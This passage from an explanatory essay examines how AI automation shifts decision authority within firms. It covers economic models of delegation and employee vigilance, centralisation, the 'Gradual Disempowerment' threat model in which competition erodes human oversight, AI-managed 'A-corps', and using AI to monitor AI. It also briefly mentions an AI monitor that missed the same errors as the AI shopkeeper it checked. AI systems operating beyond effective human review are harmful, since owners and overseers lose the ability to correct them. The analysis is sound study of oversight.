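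She also has fewer chances to discover her mistake. Out of 100 decisions, she knows the best choice in 14 or 15 and can compare it with the system's recommendation. With the weaker system, she could have made 55 such comparisons. An owner can partly solve this by thoroughly checking a random sample of decisions, even when the system seems reliable. This takes effort, but it helps her find out whether her trust is justified.

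### What happens to the person who is supposed to check

Owners often leave the checking to an employee, who may also become less careful as the system improves. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to this problem. In their model, an owner has both an AI system and an employee and must decide which gets the final say.

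In this model, the AI system sometimes finds the owner's best choice at no extra cost. The employee must make an effort to find anything, and her preferred choice differs from the owner's. If the AI system has the final say, her work matters only when the system finds nothing. If she has the final say, her work matters more often, but when she succeeds she picks her own favourite.

Suppose the employee finds a good choice 80% of the time when she works alone. Her favourite choice gives the owner 90% of the best payoff, and the owner's favourite gives her half of what she would get from her own. With the simplest version of the model's effort costs, the results are as follows.

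| AI system finds the best choice | Who has the final say | Employee finds a good choice | Owner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | Employee | 80% | 0.72 |
| 50% of the time | AI system | 40% | 0.68 |
| 50% of the time | Employee | 60% | 0.74 |
| 90% of the time | AI system | 8% | 0.91 |
| 90% of the time | Employee | 44% | 0.90 |

In this example, an AI system that finds the best choice half of the time and has the final say leaves the owner worse off than no AI system. The owner's payoff would rise to 0.86 if the employee kept working as hard as before, but the employee halves her effort. The owner gains from giving the AI system the final say only if it succeeds more than 61% of the time. But if the employee would have found a good choice only half of the time on her own, the owner would gain from any AI system, however weak.

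Letting the employee decide keeps her more alert, which helps the owner a lot when the AI system often fails. When the system succeeds 90% of the time, the owner does slightly better by letting it decide, even though the employee then almost stops looking for errors. She will seldom catch the remaining failures, so a firm that describes her as a safeguard would be relying on effort she has little reason to make.

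Athey and colleagues conclude that an owner may want a less reliable AI system than she could have, or even one whose choices the employee dislikes, because either gives the employee a reason to stay attentive. But their model leaves out bonuses and other ways to reward an employee for finding mistakes. A firm could also plant known errors among the system's recommendations and see how many the employee catches. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that "organizations need to change the way they motivate people" when AI does part of their jobs.

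The three economists did not test this theoretical result on real employees. It fits Citigroup's accident, where a trader with the right to stop a basket of orders dismissed the warnings about it without reading them all. But the trader's screen was also badly designed, so it is unclear how much weak motivation contributed.

### Will headquarters take over from local managers?

Automation may also change which people in a firm make the decisions. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because useful knowledge is scattered among people on the spot. A shopkeeper knows which customers are loyal and which supplier has spare stock, but cannot pass all of this on to a distant office.

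Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI weakens both of the usual reasons for leaving decisions to local managers, which are that their knowledge is hard to pass on and that headquarters can process only so much of it. Software can turn more of what local managers know into data, which a company can copy and send to headquarters. AI also lets headquarters process far more of that data than its human staff could.

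Their model compares two arrangements, one in which local managers own the shops they run and one in which headquarters owns them all. Managers who own their shops have more reason to invest in them, because they would keep some of the benefit if they fell out with headquarters. Headquarters can coordinate the shops, which makes everyone's investment more productive, but only for as many shops as it can keep track of. Central ownership is certain to be better if

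coordination gain > (shops ÷ shops headquarters can handle) × (1 + independence × (shops + 1) ÷ (shops − 1))

The coordination gain is the factor by which headquarters multiplies the productivity of a manager's extra investment when it directs the shops together. Independence is the share of the investment's value, before that gain, that the manager could get without headquarters.

Suppose a chain has 100 cafés and independence is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of only 20 cafés, the model guarantees that central ownership is better only when coordination makes investment at least six times as productive. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, about 1.2 times is enough. Central ownership could still be better below these levels.

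The two economists' best examples predate modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain, used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each shop would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

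Both companies clearly moved decisions away from their shops. The retail figures are weaker evidence, because a large company can still leave many decisions to local managers, and retailers also grew for other reasons. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI, and suggest testing whether firms that adopt AI centralise decisions.

Even if automation does centralise decisions, this need not weaken the owners. Decisions move from shop managers to executives, who report to the board. A board can supervise one pricing system more easily than 100 managers with their own methods. But one mistake can then affect every shop, as a single coding error affected 608 of AXA Rosenberg's portfolios. Executives also become more powerful, and if firms grow larger, each shareholder may own a smaller part of the company and have less reason to monitor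 the executives.

### Or will AI help small owners?

AI can also move knowledge from headquarters to local owners. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Goldfarb points out that much of a franchise chain's expertise is already at headquarters, where staff know about marketing and supply chains, while the local owner follows a manual. If AI gave her the same expertise, she could forecast demand and manage her stock without the chain.

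Goldfarb mentions an experiment in which individuals using AI performed as well as teams without it in an innovation challenge. He also expects access to spread quickly, since about 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024. But people who have used a chatbot may not be able to run a restaurant with one.

If Goldfarb is right, more businesses could have an owner who also makes the decisions. That would reverse part of the separation Berle and Means described, because an owner who works in her own restaurant doesn't need a board to tell her what is going on. She might still stop checking an AI system that usually gives good advice, which is the problem in the first model, and she could come to depend on the company that supplies it. Goldfarb accepts that his argument holds only if access to AI is wide and suppliers compete.

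Automation could favor central control in some industries and independent owners in others. Central control is more attractive where shops benefit greatly from acting together, as when a chain moves stock between them. Independent owners have a better chance where customers want something unusual, or where an online marketplace can handle delivery and payments without choosing what each seller offers.

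### The argument from competition

In the models so far, an owner delegates because she expects to benefit. A group of AI researchers argues that competition could leave her no choice. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. For companies, their argument has roughly four steps:

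1. AI systems become better and faster than people at decisions about investment, supplies and prices.
2. Firms that keep strict human oversight fall behind firms that give it up, and investors move their money to the second group.
3. Firms and workers stop developing skills that they expect software to replace.
4. People may remain rich, partly through the shares they own, but they direct less and less of what the economy does.

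Kulveit and colleagues call the fourth step relative disempowerment. In a worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic goods. They argue that making each AI system follow its designer's intentions would not be enough to prevent this, because the pressure comes from competition among firms.

The first step is a forecast, and progress so far has been uneven. In *AutoVend*, only one of the five language models ran its vending machines better than a set of simple rules. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, says that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls, firms may keep people in charge of the decisions that AI still handles badly. But the process does not require AI to be better at everything, because firms could also delegate many decisions to systems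 that are only slightly better than people, or just cheaper.

### Does competition punish careful firms?

Oversight also prevents losses, which complicates the second step. Suppose a retailer with annual sales of $100 million spends $1 million a year on people who supervise its software. They prevent an accident that would otherwise have a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost $60 million. Without them, the expected loss would be $1.2 million a year, so the supervision is worth more than it costs.

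Competition may not reward supervision for a long time. An unsupervised rival has an 82% chance of avoiding an accident for ten years, and if it does, it will have earned $10 million more than the supervised company. It can use that money to cut its prices or open new shops. An investor who compares the two companies' profits will probably make the mistake of backing the unsupervised one.

This is the strongest part of Kulveit and colleagues' case, because firms may give up oversight even when it is worth having. But the outcome depends on how often accidents happen. Knight Capital lost its independence after one morning of trading losses, and Zillow closed its home-buying business within months of raising its offers. Where frequent mistakes ruin careless firms, competition can favour careful ones. It protects much less against rare disasters or harm to others.

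Regulation can change the result. If every retailer has to spend the $1 million, none gains by avoiding it. All American brokers must use pre-trade limits, so none falls behind domestic rivals by having them. But foreign competitors may face looser rules. Regulators may also fail to keep up with the technology, which Kulveit and colleagues consider likely.

Firms also have options between strict human oversight and none. An automatic limit can check an order in a fraction of a second, and a person can examine a small sample of prices after they take effect. These controls cost much less than having a person approve every decision. The argument from competition applies much more to oversight that makes a firm wait for a person than to limits that people set in advance.

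### Can a firm take its decisions back?

Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement that resembles much of today's automation. A subordinate acts without asking, and his superior can stop him afterwards, but she loses something by doing so. She steps in only if she would lose more by letting him continue. Her real authority therefore depends partly on how much she would lose by stopping him.

In the third step of the argument, returning to human decision-making would become more expensive as people with the necessary skills leave. Suppose a retailer still employs people who know how to set prices, and could return to human pricing for $2 million. If its software is going to earn $10 million less than human pricing would, the retailer will switch back. Ten years later, those people have left and nobody has trained replacements, so switching back would cost $20 million. The retailer is now better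 off accepting the $10 million loss. The owners' legal rights have not changed, but they have become less useful.

It may be cheaper for the firm to buy different software. Owners do not need to be able to do an executive's job as long as they can replace her, and the same could be true of a pricing system. To replace it, they would need a rival supplier, a copy of the firm's data, and someone who can tell whether the new system is better. They would be in a much weaker position if the firm relied on a single supplier for the software, the data, and the evaluation.

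A firm can limit the cost of changing course by letting people make some of the decisions. For example, the retailer could have its staff price 2% of its products, chosen at random. This would keep their skills in use and show how the software's prices compare with theirs. But it costs money every year, and a manager under pressure to cut costs may see the staff as an obvious saving.

### Does the law keep control in human hands?

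The fourth step seems to leave out ownership. If AI makes a company extremely profitable, the profit belongs to the company, and its shareholders benefit. They can spend any dividends they receive as they like, and businesses will compete to sell them things. It is not obvious how AI systems would come to control most of the economy's resources while people own the companies.

Automation could move control away from owners if companies kept their profits. The board, not the shareholders, decides whether to pay a dividend. If directors always approved an AI system's plans to reinvest the profit, shareholders would own an increasingly valuable company without influencing what it did. They could still replace the directors or sell their shares. Owners would lose control for good only if both the current shareholders and any later buyers were unable or unwilling to replace the directors.

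Delaware law requires directors to be human, but it does not require them to form their own opinion of every plan. Some legal scholars would go further and let AI agents run companies openly. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would manage. The A-corp resembles Delaware's proposed company for AI agents, but its main purpose is to make it possible to tell which AI agent did what.

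Each A-corp would have a digital certificate, and no contract or payment would count as the company's own without it. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AI agents. The law would require every A-corp to have an identifiable human owner, so a court could trace any of its actions to a person. That person might have to pay for harm she could reasonably have prevented.

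Arbel and colleagues expect competition to eliminate A-corps whose AI agents work against one another. The surviving companies would pursue consistent goals, which would generally match those of their top AI managers. That might make the companies easier to govern, because a company that wants to keep its money has a reason to obey the law. But an owner would want the company to pursue her goals, and the proposal does not ensure that the AI managers share them. It would keep the assets under human ownership without reducing the separation of ownership and control.

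Ownership is therefore a good answer to the worry that AI systems will legally own the economy, but a weaker one to the worry about who directs it. An A-corp's owner would keep real authority only if she could withdraw the certificate and had enough information to know when she should.

### How far firms delegate today

There is little good evidence of how much firms let software decide. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues thought that people had handed over only a small share of economic choices to software, in areas such as product recommendations, trading and logistics. They gave no figure, and they wrote before Anthropic's first AI-run shop opened.

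Arbel and colleagues point to AI systems that have completed software tasks that take experts nearly five hours, making many decisions along the way that nobody reviewed. AI agents can therefore do substantial work on their own, but a firm may still check the finished work before using it.

Companies' own accounts of who makes their decisions are unreliable. RealPage's statements about how often landlords accepted its recommended rents were hard to reconcile with each other. Andon Labs' co-founder said its shops had no human decision-makers, but the company later prompted and reviewed the first dismissal of a worker by Luna, its AI agent.

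None of this can be compared with the 81% in the illustration. To measure real authority, a firm would have to record how many of a system's decisions take effect without review, how many are changed by people, and how long people spend on the ones they approve. If a company reports that people supervise all of its AI agents' work, that could mean anything from a careful review to a glance at a summary.

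### Can owners use AI to watch AI?

If AI reduces the effort of making decisions, it should also reduce the effort of checking them. Suppose that, in the illustration, a monitoring tool halves the effort needed to work out the best choice. With the better system, the owner would then work it out 29% of the time instead of 14.5%, and the system would in effect make about 67% of the decisions, down from 81%.

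The benefit of cheaper checking depends on whether the owner was right to trust the system. If the system's choices give her 90% of the best payoff, as she believes, cheaper checking raises her payoff by only about 0.01. If they actually give her 50%, her payoff rises by about 0.07, from 0.54 to 0.61. A monitoring tool is therefore most valuable to owners who trust the system too much, but it may be hard to sell to them because they don't think they need it.

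The tool also has to find mistakes that the first system misses. Seymour Cash did this poorly because it had too many of the same weaknesses as the AI shopkeeper. A monitor that uses different data or a simple rule, such as comparing the accounts with the bank balance, may be more useful than a second copy of a very capable model.

Boards have been slow to adopt such tools. Jørgensen expects monitoring to become more continuous, but cites a July 2026 Deloitte survey in which nearly half of public companies had not yet formally enabled or standardised AI use in board work. Most also had no AI policy specifically for the board. Some directors probably use AI without company approval, but they are unlikely to have direct access to the company's operating data.

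Outside shareholders have even less information. An AI tool can read every public filing in minutes, but it cannot examine price changes or overrides that the company has not published. Better monitoring may therefore help boards supervise managers while leaving shareholders as dependent on the board as before.

### How reliability limits delegation

A firm will not delegate a decision to software if the expected cost of mistakes is higher than the cost of checking. Suppose a person can check a decision for $5 and always catches a mistake. If the software is wrong 1% of the time, checking is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than $500. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the threshold rises to $5,000. Firms therefore hand small decisions to the software first and leave large ones to people until the software becomes much more reliable.

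This fits Aghion and Tirole's prediction that superiors will keep the decisions that matter most to them. It also suggests that owners could benefit from automated pricing for years without letting software decide on a merger. Mergers are rare, so the firm has little data on similar decisions, and a mistake could cost billions.

The rule depends on an accurate error rate, which a firm usually measures in common situations. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that machine-learning systems handle frequent patterns well but can fail in rare ones, where people still have an advantage. A system might be wrong 0.1% of the time in a normal week and 20% of the time in a flood or a financial crisis. According to Athey and colleagues' model, many normal weeks would also have given the employee little reason to stay alert.

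Reviewing decisions one at a time can also hide a large total loss. Knight Capital lost about $460 million on roughly 4 million trades, an average of about $115 each. If a check cost $5 and 1% of trades were errors, checking a trade would save only about $1.15 on average, so no single trade would have seemed worth checking. The firm needed a limit on the combined size of its trades.
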